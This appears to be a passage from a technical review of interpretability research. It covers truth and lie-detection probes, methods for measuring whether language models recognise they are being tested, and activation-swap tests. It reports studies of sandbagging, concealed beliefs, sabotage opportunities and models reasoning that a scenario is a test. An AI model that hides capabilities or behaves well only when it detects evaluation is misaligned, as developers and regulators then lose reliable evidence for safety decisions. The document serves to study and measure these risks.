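The first probe gets both affirmative statements right and both negated ones wrong. The second probe, trained on all four rows, uses only the first coordinate because association no longer predicts truth in this crossed design. Real activations may have a similar structure. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) credits Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler with finding that truth occupies two dimensions, one of them tied to whether a statement is affirmative or negated, and that probes trained only on affirmative statements fail on negated ones.

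Negation also separates truth from probability. Marks and Tegmark measured how well the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement correlates with its truth. The correlation was 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones, because the model assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that works on both sets cannot be detecting only probable text.

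With these data, Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on one topic often worked on others. Some failures depended on model size. In a 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements of the form "*x* is larger than *y*" separated along one direction, and those with "smaller" separated along the opposite one. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both sets separated along the same direction. Marks and Tegmark also altered the activations along the directions they had found, which made models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. They conclude that sufficiently large models have a direction for the truth of factual statements. Their evidence is much better than CCS's, but they deliberately chose simple, uncontroversial facts, so in most of their data the true statements are also the ones people commonly believe.

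### Four criteria for belief

A probe can also be accurate without measuring what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an investor who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but the uncle doesn't believe them and buys shares according to his own predictions.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four criteria for calling a representation belief-like. Each is a matter of degree.

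- **Accuracy:** the truth values decoded from it are mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** they roughly obey the rules of logic and probability, and rewording a statement does not change them.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of decoding works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on the representation, in the way one would expect of a belief, when it works out what to output.

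Azaria and Mitchell's probes show why accuracy is not enough, and CCS shows why coherence is not enough either. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. A model could track truth differently for each subject, but then researchers couldn't extend a probe from questions they can answer to questions they can't.

The uncle's case fails the use criterion, which is the hardest to test. If a researcher changes a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is". Changing a belief has no such fixed effect, because true beliefs help both honest and deceptive systems, and the two will produce different text. Marks and Tegmark's intervention tests the use criterion only when the model's task is to judge whether a statement is true.

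Herrmann and Levinstein relate accuracy to the principle of charity, which the philosopher Donald Davidson proposed for interpreting speakers of an unknown language. To begin, an interpreter has to assume that the speakers are mostly right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. The tester's judgement is likewise an explicit starting assumption, and a probe that agrees with it can still fail the other criteria. For example, a probe that tracks "true and contains no negation" passes the accuracy test on affirmative statements but fails on coherence.

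"Commonly believed" is harder to exclude. It agrees with truth on well-known facts, is fairly coherent, and applies to every subject. It would also help a model predict what people write, which is why Farquhar and colleagues expect models to represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. The four criteria alone do not distinguish the model's own beliefs from its representation of someone else's, so the tester also needs cases where the two differ.

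### When true, commonly said and endorsed differ

TruthfulQA is a collection of questions that can lead people, and models that imitate them, to repeat misconceptions. Farquhar and colleagues found that methods that use no labels did poorly on it when Chinchilla was given a plain prompt, but did better when the prompt included an instruction to read questions literally and ignore common myths. Nothing determines which prompt gives access to the model's own view. Probes for evaluation awareness also depend on wording in this way.

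Role-play separates truth from what the speaker endorses. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models adopt personas whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses. They tested eight existing probes, and many failed to flag the falsehoods reliably. The failures were clearest when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same persona. If only the false answers come from a conspiracy theorist, a probe can succeed by detecting the persona instead of the falsehood, so keeping the persona fixed removes a confound. Von Klinski and colleagues recommend training data in which truth is not correlated with concepts such as persona.

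In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of truth, including definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on one kind generally worked on the others, but they failed on some kinds of lying, including sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Ying and colleagues conclude that models contain directions that range from those shared across most kinds of truth to those specific to one. The later training that turns a model into a chatbot moved its representation of sycophantic lying further from the rest.

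Truth directions also break down when a model has to calculate intermediate results to judge a statement, according to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), which found them reliable mainly for recalled facts. Probes on early layers seem to pick up surface features. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest why models might represent truth at all. True statements tend to occur near other true statements, so a model can predict text better if it registers whether the text so far has been accurate. A very small model trained on such data first memorised individual facts and later developed a direction that separated true from false. This mechanism fits the finding that truth directions work best for recalled facts, since it could explain why models represent the accuracy of familiar facts but does not obviously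 explain why they would represent the truth of claims that rarely appear in text.

CCS and similar methods also assume that "true" and "false" are opposites. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained probes with more than two classes on 16 models and found that the directions for "is true" and "is false" were not opposite, which a two-class probe could not have revealed.

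### From false statements to lies

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) adopts a definition from Pacchiardi and colleagues under which an answer is a lie only if the speaker knows the correct one. Whoever labels data for lie detection must therefore decide what the model knows. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Liars' Bench, a collection of model responses, counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and answered incorrectly about a statement that it otherwise gets right. This rule is sensible, but it assumes that what the model "knows" under one prompt carries over to another.

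On similar data, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained probes that distinguished deceptive from non-deceptive arguments with more than 90% accuracy in the best cases. They then removed the direction a probe had used, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated the process. They found between 20 and nearly 100 directions that encode deception, depending on the model. Because there are so many, a probe's success is weak evidence that its direction is *the* representation of deception in the model. Some of the directions may track features that merely accompany deceptive arguments.

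Writing style is one such feature. Probes trained in the standard way perform worse when the style changes, but *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) attributes this to narrow training data. When the training texts varied in style, the probes scored a random deceptive text as more deceptive than a random honest one about 98% of the time, even in styles they had not seen. Varying the style helped in much the same way as adding negated statements did.

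A probe should also do better than simply asking the model. When researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked models to classify their own statements as truthful or not, the models averaged 82% on the same measure. The researchers' best method raised this to 88%.

The most demanding of these tests used models trained to hold a known hidden belief and state the opposite. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) compared four lie detectors. On 31 openly available models instructed to lie, all four improved as the models became more capable. On 13 models trained to conceal beliefs, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse, but a judge that read the model's written reasoning reached an accuracy of 0.82, with lies and honest answers weighted equally. Cooney attributes part of the judge's success to how he verified the hidden beliefs. He used the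 same kind of written reasoning, which favoured beliefs that appear in writing and so made the test easier for the judge. He concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception, because a speaker can mislead without saying anything false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some reliably misled in this way.

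## Whether a model can tell that it is being tested

Lie detection, like the other tests so far, assumes that a model responds in a test as it would elsewhere. That assumption fails if the model recognises the test and changes its behaviour. In 2024, Anthropic reported that Claude 3 Opus found an out-of-place statement while searching a long text and remarked that it might have been "inserted as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

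*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use, which researchers call *deployment*. A model with this ability could hide a dangerous skill during a test (*sandbagging*) or behave well only when it detects that it is being checked. It could also behave worse in a test if it treats its actions there as having no real consequences. Developers and governments rely on test results to decide whether a model is safe to release. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

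Researchers have three main ways to measure evaluation awareness. They can ask the model whether it is being tested, look for unprompted mentions of testing in its output, or compare its activations during tests and ordinary use. Each method requires them to decide what counts as a test.

### Asking the model

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues showed nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from deployment. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen deployment one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues report in *EvalDetectBench* (2026) that the best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model carries out a task with software tools. Devbunova reports that people reached about 0.92.

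Li and colleagues ran a similar test on 12 newer models with 746 transcripts. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest model from each of three commercial developers did better than that developer's older models.

Asking a model about evaluations may itself make it suspicious. AUROC partly corrects for this because it depends only on how the transcripts rank, which stays the same if the question raises every score equally. But if the question raises suspicion mainly about ambiguous deployment transcripts, AUROC changes, and Li and colleagues see no way to measure this effect by asking the model. The method also assumes that models answer honestly, which neither they nor earlier researchers tested.

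A model's answer also depends on how the question is worded. Li and colleagues wrote or adapted 20 questions and chose the best combination of up to five for each model. On transcripts from a software benchmark and from GDPval, a collection of realistic professional tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "evaluation" when asked about the motivation behind the interaction, but nearly always did when asked about the interaction's origin. Both answers are reasonable, since a benchmark can contain useful work. "Is this a test?" therefore combines several questions, which a model may answer differently.

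Some testers explain the difference between a test and deployment in the question itself. A prompt in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes an audit as designed to learn about an assistant's tendencies without asking about them directly, using simulated tool results. The model must then estimate the probability that a transcript comes from deployment. A good score would show that the model can apply the tester's category when it is explained, but not that the model sorts its inputs this way on its own. The test is still useful, because a model that fails even with the explanation is unlikely to recognise tests unprompted.

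Li and colleagues also found that scores can be confounded by which model wrote the transcript. Six models each judged deployment transcripts from all six, with about 50 transcripts per combination. Since every transcript came from deployment, the writer should not have affected the scores. But which model wrote the transcript explained 11.25% of the variance, and every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as most like deployment. If most of a tester's deployment transcripts come from one model and most of the evaluation transcripts from another, a judge can partly separate them by writing style.

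Using the model under test to regenerate the end of each conversation barely helped, even when Li and colleagues replaced the last nine messages. They recommend collecting deployment transcripts from the same family of models as the judge.

### Reading what the model writes

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers search this text for remarks about being tested, which avoids suggesting the idea to the model by asking about it. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, which found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming. They also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training.

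These rates are lower bounds, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues report that Anthropic acknowledges this in its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview. Developers therefore also examine activations. The Claude Opus 4.7 report, from the same month, describes changing a model's safety-relevant behaviour by altering activations along directions related to evaluation awareness. Google and OpenAI have also reported on evaluation awareness in their own models, but *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* observes that developers use different measures, which makes their figures hard to compare.

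Researchers also have to decide which remarks count as signs of awareness. In the same paper, GPT-5.4 judged 30,000 outputs from open models twice, with different instructions. The strict instructions used a scale from 0 to 3, defined each score and told the judge to choose the lower score when in doubt. The loose ones asked for a number from 0 to 100 and defined only the two ends. On versions of the Olmo3 models that had been trained as assistants, the judge found some sign of awareness in about 3% to 6% of outputs with the strict instructions and 57% to 67% with the loose ones.

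The researchers read a sample of the disagreements and found that the loose version gave high scores to reasoning about an assigned role, such as a shop manager wondering how to explain a closure. Only 4 of 80 such outputs mentioned testing. The strict version is clearly better here, but the researchers could tell only because they already had a view of what counts as expressing evaluation awareness.

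### Real tasks in a simulated setting

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, combines these two methods. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research if they worked as assistants inside an AI company. Another model played the user and made up the results of the tested model's tool calls. The researchers based the simulated setting on Claude Code, a programming assistant, to make it more convincing.

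They separate two reasons a model might suspect a test, which are that the task may be unusual or the environment may look fake. To measure the effect of the environment alone, they summarised tasks from records of AISI staff using Claude Code and ran the same tasks in the simulation. Models then saw one real transcript and one simulated one, and chose which came from an evaluation. Most of the models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. All the real transcripts came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each model had produced the simulated ones it judged, so differences in writing style could have raised or lowered the other models' accuracy.

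The sabotage scenarios were much easier to recognise, and the models often explained their choice by citing the high stakes. Souly and colleagues conclude that they have mostly solved the problem of the fake environment for these models, but not the problem of the unusual task.

Souly and colleagues have data on ordinary tasks in both real use and simulation, but on sabotage opportunities only in simulation, because models are probably not yet deployed in such situations. A model that called every high-stakes request a test would therefore do well on these data, even if it had no wider notion of a test. Souly and colleagues argue that this matters less if such requests become common in deployment, because the model would then be just as likely to call the real ones tests, and the evaluation would still predict its behaviour.

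Souly and colleagues also counted unprompted remarks that the situation might be a test, including tentative ones. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 made such remarks in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never did, but the researchers had no access to its reasoning. Models that raised the possibility often went on to treat the situation as real. After people reviewed a sample of the suspicious cases, the researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models. They warn that a model inclined to sabotage might wait until it was confident that nobody would catch it.

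### Subtracting average activations

Researchers can look for evaluation awareness in a model's activations without asking the model about it or waiting for its output to mention testing. They usually average the activations for test prompts and for deployment prompts, then subtract one average from the other.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, applied this method to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. For one of their six sets of pairs, they asked the model whether it was aware of being in an evaluation and recorded its activations on the answer letters for "yes" and "no". For each set, they built a probe at each of the model's 80 layers and kept the best one. They chose and scored these probes on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, a collection of questions about a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, with items labeled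 "testing" or "deployment". The six probes reached AUROCs from 0.642 to 0.829.

Nguyen and colleagues continued with the yes/no probe, which scored 0.816 and worked best on other data. They compared it with three simple alternatives on the same items: prompt length (AUROC 0.584), the number of special characters (0.598), and random directions (0.517). They concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness.

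The comparison with random directions is weaker than it looks, because Nguyen and colleagues chose the best of 80 layers for their probe by its performance on these same items but tested random directions only at that layer. Picking the best of 80 random results would also have given a figure above 0.517. If "yes" in the training pairs always meant a test, the direction could also partly represent agreement.

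Nguyen and colleagues then applied the probe to four datasets that researchers use to study deception in AI systems. It classified 100% of the prompts about insider trading as test-like, 94.2% of those about sandbagging, 80.6% of those about role-play, and 37.0% of those about lying. They took this as a sign that models may recognise current safety tests as artificial. They also noticed that the prompts classified as tests tended to be more structured, and that the probe misclassified real users' maths questions as tests when they resembled benchmark items.

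Changing the model's activations along the probe's direction had little effect on its behaviour. The model answered 58.6% of questions about hazardous knowledge correctly, but only 15.6% when the prompt told it to underperform. Changing the activations recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the model was deployed recovered 83%.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried 15 features that another method had found in the activations. The best recovered about 25%, but an unrelated control, a feature for Japanese emoticons, recovered nearly 22%. They suggest that the model doesn't use its representation of evaluation when it underperforms on these questions. That would not be surprising, since the model already had its instructions in the prompt.

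### Benchmark format

The structured prompts that Nguyen and colleagues noticed point to the problem that Devbunova's crossed design exposed, which is that a probe can detect a prompt's format instead of its purpose. After a language model rewrote deployment prompts as benchmark questions, the standard probe classified 94.5% of them as "evaluation". Retraining on all four combinations of purpose and format cut this to 7.2%.

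Devbunova ruled out several other explanations for the first figure. The median chat prompt was originally 113 characters long, compared with 248 for benchmark questions, so Devbunova selected chat prompts to match the benchmark lengths. The probe still classified almost all the chat prompts as deployment after they were rewritten in a formal, academic tone, which means it was responding to layout more than to style. Some of the benchmark-style rewrites accidentally included answers. Removing these raised the error rate from between 55% and 70% to about 94%, so the leaked answers had been hiding part of the effect of format.

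This is strong evidence that the standard contrast produces a probe for benchmark format. The retrained probe's success is weaker evidence that it detects the evaluation context, because each prompt's source still predicts its label. Devbunova tested the retrained probe on a random fifth of the same data, and every source in that fifth also appears in the training set. The free-form evaluation prompts were also shorter than the others, which gave the probe another way to identify them.

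Another of Devbunova's results fits this explanation. AdvBench and HarmBench are collections of harmful requests used in safety testing, and the retrained probe labelled none of 920 prompts from them as evaluation. Neither collection was in the training data. A probe that had learned to recognise tests in general might have flagged some of these prompts. However, a harmful request can look exactly like something a real user would write, so the text may have contained nothing to detect. Devbunova concludes only that such probes should not serve as general safety monitors, and does not use the result to check whether the probe used source as a proxy for context.

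A more direct check would be to test the retrained probe on both kinds of prompt from sources that were not in its training data. If the error rate stayed near 7.2%, the source of the prompts would be a much less likely explanation for the probe's accuracy.

The problem also affects methods that use probes for measurement. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* describes a procedure that uses a probe to score how realistic a prompt is, rewrites the prompt to look more like deployment, and compares the model's responses to the two versions. On 371 role-playing items, the rewriting raised the average probe score by 30%. The increase is evidence of greater realism only if the probe measures realism. A probe that detected benchmark format instead would also score the prompts as more realistic if the rewriting removed that format.

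### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

The wording of the contrast can matter as much as the format. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues tested 15 models ranging from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters and reported that evaluation awareness increases with size. A 2026 study of 11 models by Archit Manek found that it decreases with size. Each study used a single set of contrasting prompts.

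Noël wrote six ways to announce an evaluation and six ways to describe deployment, and put identical tasks in each of the 36 pairings. Models were scored on 400 questions and requests from the part of the Situational Awareness Dataset that Nguyen and colleagues had used. A model's score was the greatest distance between its AUROC and 0.5 at any layer, so a score of 0.2 means an AUROC of 0.7 or 0.3.

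The table gives the scores of four Qwen2.5 models for three of the combinations. All three describe the evaluation in the same way, as a trial watched by human supervisors, and differ only in how they describe deployment. The last column gives the correlation between the score and the logarithm of the model's size.

| Description of deployment | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
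| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| An app sending a routine request | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who happened to write the first description would conclude that larger models are more aware of being tested, while one who wrote the third would conclude the opposite. Across all 36 combinations, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94; 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative. The correlations that Chaudhary and Manek reported both fall within this range.

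With only four models, a correlation can be large by chance. In the last row, for example, the correlation comes almost entirely from the smallest model. Noël therefore split the scoring items into halves and measured the slope of the score against model size in each half. The 36 slopes from one half correlated at 0.776 with those from the other, which gives an estimated reliability of 0.874 for the full set of items. So a given wording produces much the same trend on new items, and the differences between wordings are not just noise. Two more model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2, also showed both positive and negative trends.

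The directions also depended on the wording. Two directions from the same wording but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Two from different wordings had a similarity of about 0.37, an angle of 68 degrees. Noël concludes that a direction found this way tells researchers more about the wording they chose than about the concept of evaluation.

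The directions might also disagree because the model separates kinds of test that the tester groups under the single word "evaluation". The six announcements described different kinds, including a benchmark, a certification, a leaderboard and an attempt to provoke bad behaviour. Noël found that 27.3% of the variance in the directions was common to all the wordings, which is consistent with a general notion of testing but doesn't establish one.

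### How much of the score belongs to the model

Noël used generalizability theory to work out what the scores measure. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out the theory in 1972 for measurements that depend on the tester's choices. An exam mark, for example, depends on the student, the examiner and the questions. If one examiner is simply stricter than another, students' marks shift but their ranking stays the same. If examiners disagree about which students are better, the ranking depends on who marks the papers. Adding more questions won't fix this, but averaging over more examiners will.

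In Noël's study the models take the place of the students, the wordings that of the examiners, and the scoring items that of the questions. The theory splits the variance of the scores into a part for each of these and a part for each interaction between them. When a tester averages over *k* wordings and *n* samples of items, the reliability of the ranking of models is:

Eρ²(k, n) = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(mw)/k + σ²(mi)/n + σ²(res)/(kn)]

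σ²(m) is the variance due to real differences between the models. The interaction σ²(mw) measures how much the models' ranking changes with the wording, σ²(mi) measures how much it changes with the items, and σ²(res) is the remaining variance. A reliability of 1 means that the ranking would be the same with any other wordings and items, and 0.80 is a conventional minimum. The formula omits the general effect of a wording because raising every model's score equally doesn't change the ranking.

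Suppose the four variances are 1, 40, 3 and 4. With one wording and one sample of items, the reliability is 1/48, or about 0.02. Using a thousand samples of items with one wording raises it only to 0.024, because the wording variance of 40 stays in the denominator. Using a thousand wordings with one sample of items raises it to about 0.25.

Noël found the same pattern in the four Qwen2.5 models. Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in scores, and the usual design, with one wording and one sample of items, had a reliability of 0.018. Unlimited items would raise the reliability to 0.021, and unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. If the models differed as much as published scores suggest, about nine wordings would raise it to 0.80. With the smaller differences Noël measured, reaching 0.80 would also require more items, however many wordings were used.

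Unreported technical choices also affected the results. Published descriptions often don't specify which layers count, whether the researcher dropped blank tokens before averaging, or how the prompt file marks the end of a line. When Noël included 12 variants that all fit one published description, the choice of variant accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component.

These percentages apply to Noël's design, not to evaluation probes in general. Wording accounts for more of the variance when the set of wordings is more varied, and four models from one family are weak evidence of how much models differ. On the two other families, the reliability of the usual design was at most 0.263, which is still low but well above 0.018. The conclusion that one wording is not enough to rank models is much better supported than any of these figures.

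### A direction with shuffled labels

A low share of variance could mean that the models are all about equally aware of being tested. Noël also checked whether the scores reflect awareness at all, by adapting the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang devised for grammar probes.

Manek had released 204 questions, each with two answers, one implying a test and the other deployment. Let *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* be a model's activations on the two answers to question *i*. The published direction is the average of *aᵢ* − *bᵢ*. To build the baseline, Noël multiplied each difference by +1 or −1 at random before averaging:

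d = (1/204) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), where each sᵢ is +1 or −1

This keeps the questions, the answers and the procedure, but the direction no longer depends on which answer implied a test. Noël scored many such directions to see how well a meaningless one does. Across four models and two prompt formats, the average baseline was between 70% and 116% of the published score. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, and the baseline was 0.220 with one format and 0.203 with the other. No model beat the baseline by two standard deviations under both formats.

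A meaningless direction can do this well partly because the score is the best result from any layer and counts separation of either sign, so it can never fall below zero. The two groups of scoring items also differ in so many ways that many directions will separate them to some extent. Items labelled "testing" are artificial multiple-choice questions, while those labelled "deployment" are requests from real users. A simple classifier that Noël trained only on word counts separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993 on items it had not seen. Words such as "choice" and "would" pointed to testing, and "write" and "me" to deployment.

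This undermines Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, which tested only two of the available surface features, length and special characters. Both separated the same items poorly. The word-count classifier's 0.993 and their probe's 0.816 are not directly comparable, because the classifier learned from labelled items and the probe did not. But the classifier's score shows that a probe could have reached 0.816 from surface features alone.

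Chaudhary and colleagues' claim that scores rise with model size survived the correction that Noël could apply. Taking the best of many layers inflates scores, and larger models usually have more layers, so this alone might have produced the trend. When Noël subtracted the expected inflation, the correlation between score and size fell only from +0.600 to +0.561. But the check with shuffled labels would have required the original prompts and a new run of all 15 models, and nobody has measured the same models with a variety of wordings. The trend is therefore real for Chaudhary and colleagues' prompts, but might still reverse with others.

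Noël's main results come from open models with at most 7 billion parameters, and the largest model in the additional families had 32 billion. Noël criticizes the measuring instrument and takes no position on whether models represent being tested. A model could have a clear internal representation of being tested that these prompts and scoring items fail to isolate.

### Sixteen matched pairs

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, also from August 2026, avoids some of these problems. Its probe comes from the 16 matched pairs described earlier, which contrast a real user with an AI evaluator. Hua and colleagues wrote the pairs for a model they had trained to behave differently under evaluation. Both prompts in a pair have the same format, so the probe's direction cannot come directly from a difference between benchmark questions and chat.

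The researchers tested the direction on six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. The test set had 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, and 100 from WildChat, a record of real conversations with a chatbot, none of which they had used to build the direction. In every model the AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer, while random directions stayed near 0.5. A direction built from prompts that name an evaluator can therefore also help distinguish benchmark prompts from real conversations, even though the benchmark prompts may not mention an evaluator. This is better evidence than success on more prompts of the same kind.

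But the test prompts still differ in topic, style and length, as the paper acknowledges. Matching the pairs on these features doesn't stop the network from associating them with evaluation. Text about evaluators often appears near exam questions, so the word "evaluator" may shift the activations in the same direction as an exam format does. The probe could then separate MASK from WildChat by format, even though no pair differed in format. Testing the probe on Devbunova's four groups would show how much of its success depends on format.

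The random directions are also a limited check. Reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3, so random directions average 0.5 even on prompts that are easy to separate. Randomly swapping the prompts within each of the 16 pairs, as in Noël's baseline, would test more directly whether it matters which prompt mentions the evaluator. The pairs also use only one basic contrast, between a user and an evaluator, so Noël's objection to relying on a single wording applies.

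Results from Nemotron3-49B suggest caution, because a direction that works on some benchmarks can reverse on another. The model's activations at the last token separated the two sets only in the earliest layers. When the researchers averaged over all tokens, the middle layers separated them too, but the wrong way round, with an AUROC of about 0.3. The direction had pointed the right way on two other benchmarks, which the researchers had used to set the threshold. Probes for truth reversed similarly on negated statements, because they had picked up a feature that accompanied truth only in affirmative statements.

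The paper also followed the Olmo3 models through training. The direction already separated the test prompts in the base models, before any training as an assistant, and worked better after the first stage of that training. A base model has only learned to predict text, so it is more plausibly distinguishing two kinds of document than two situations it might be in. The direction changed considerably when the models became assistants and hardly at all afterwards, but this doesn't show whether it had come to represent the model's own situation.

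The probe did not predict whether the models wrote about being tested. Across 1,000 MASK prompts, the correlation between the probe's score and the judge's rating of unprompted awareness was below 0.19 in every model, and mostly no higher than for random directions. The models rarely mentioned tests, with at least 93.9% of outputs rated zero, so there was little variation to predict. A model might also detect a test without mentioning it. For both reasons, the low correlation does not show whether the probe works.

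The strongest new evidence comes from changing the activations. When the researchers pushed them towards the evaluation side of the direction, the average rating on the 0-to-3 scale rose by about 0.2 points in Olmo3-32B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 1.5 in Qwen3-8B. In Qwen3-32B the effect was irregular, and strong pushes often produced no output. In the first three models, the direction therefore affects whether they write about being tested, which reading the activations alone could not have shown.

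It is harder to say what the models were responding to. The direction comes from prompts that mention an AI evaluator, so adding it may only make evaluation a more likely topic, as putting the word in the prompt would. To show that the direction makes a model treat its situation as a test, researchers would need to find changes in more than how much it talks about tests, such as how often it refuses harmful requests or how hard it tries on a task. Nguyen and colleagues looked for a change in performance with their own direction and found almost none.

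## Swapping activations to test for grammatical number and names

Pushing a model's activations along a direction, as researchers did for evaluation awareness, shows that the direction can affect the output. But the tester chooses how hard to push, and a strong push can produce activations that no ordinary input would. An interchange intervention is more controlled because the new values are ones the network itself has computed. The tester runs the network on two inputs, replaces part of the activations in one run with the same part from the other, and lets the network finish.

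Researchers adopted these swaps because a probe can find information in a network's activations but cannot show whether the network uses it. If swapping only the information about whether a noun is singular changes the verb, the network's output depends on that information. It is difficult to find the part of the activations that holds only that information, and most disputes about the method concern how much freedom the tester has in looking for it.

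### From "key" to "keys"

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the openings "The key next to the counter", which should continue with "is", and "The keys next to the counter", which should continue with "are". The hypothesis is a simple causal model in which the noun determines one inner variable, its number (singular or plural), and the number determines the verb. Testing whether a network works this way takes five steps.

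1. Choose a base input, "The key next to the counter", and a source input, "The keys next to the counter".
2. Run the network on both and record the activations at one layer, at the word "key" or "keys".
3. Run the network on the base again. At that layer and word, replace the part of the activations that supposedly holds number with the values from the source.
4. Let the remaining layers run, and note which verb is more probable.
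5. Make the matching change in the simple model, by keeping the base sentence but setting its number to plural. The simple model then predicts "are".

The swap succeeds if the network and the simple model give the same verb. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of pairs for which they do. Here are four possible results:

| Base noun | Source noun | Simple model's prediction | Network's verb after the swap |
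|---|---|---|---|
| key | keys | are | are |
| keys | key | is | is |
| key | dog | is | is |
| dogs | key | is | are |

Three of the four match, so the accuracy is 75%. This figure depends on the choice of pairs. A swap that changed nothing would match only in the third row and score 25%, but it would score 100% if both nouns in every pair had the same grammatical number. Replacing *all* the activations at the noun could also score 100%, but it wouldn't show where the network represents grammatical number, because it would also transfer everything else about the noun.

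### Learning which part to swap

A network need not have a separate neuron for number. Suppose a layer has two neurons, *a* and *b*. The network outputs "is" if *a* + *b* is positive and "are" if it is negative, while *a* − *b* is positive for animals and negative for things. Let "key" be (−1, 3) and "dogs" be (1, −3). If the tester replaces the first neuron's value for "key" with its value for "dogs", the result is (1, 3), and the verb is still "is". Replacing the second value instead gives (−1, −3) and changes the verb to "are", as intended. But the same swap fails from "dog", at (3, −1), into "keys", at (−3, 1), because the result is (−3, −1) and the verb stays "are".

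The tester has to swap the sum of the two neurons and leave their difference alone. For a direction *u* of length 1, the swap is

h* = h(base) + [u · (h(source) − h(base))] u

where each *h* is a list of activations and the dot product measures how far the two inputs differ along *u*. With *u* = (1, 1)/√2, "key" becomes (−3, 1). Its sum has changed from 2 to −2, so the verb is now "are", and its difference is still −4. These are exactly the activations for "keys".

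Atticus Geiger and colleagues devised distributed alignment search, which finds such directions automatically. It rotates the activations, swaps *k* of the rotated coordinates (one in the example) and rotates the result back. Training adjusts only the rotation, not the network's weights, so that the network's output after a swap matches the simple model's as often as possible. The tester then measures how often the two match on new pairs. A later version, boundless distributed alignment search, also learns how many coordinates to swap. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses the method to look for the part of a model's activations that determines its choice of pronoun.

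Fitting a rotation doesn't guarantee a match. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for the carry in two versions of a model doing four-digit arithmetic. The pairs were matched so that a successful swap would change only one digit of the answer. On new problems, the swap produced the predicted answer 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other. The model may still represent the carry at another layer, or in a form that no rotation can isolate.

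Whether a swap works depends on the network, so this test is a real improvement on one where the tester's labels decide everything. But the tester still chooses the sentence pairs, the variable, the layer, the word and the kind of map. Training also targets the tester's predictions, so the search can find the best place for "number" but cannot find a different variable. For instance, every plural noun in the table ends in "s", so a direction for "ends in 's'" would do as well as one for number unless the test included a plural such as "children".

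### Any network, any algorithm

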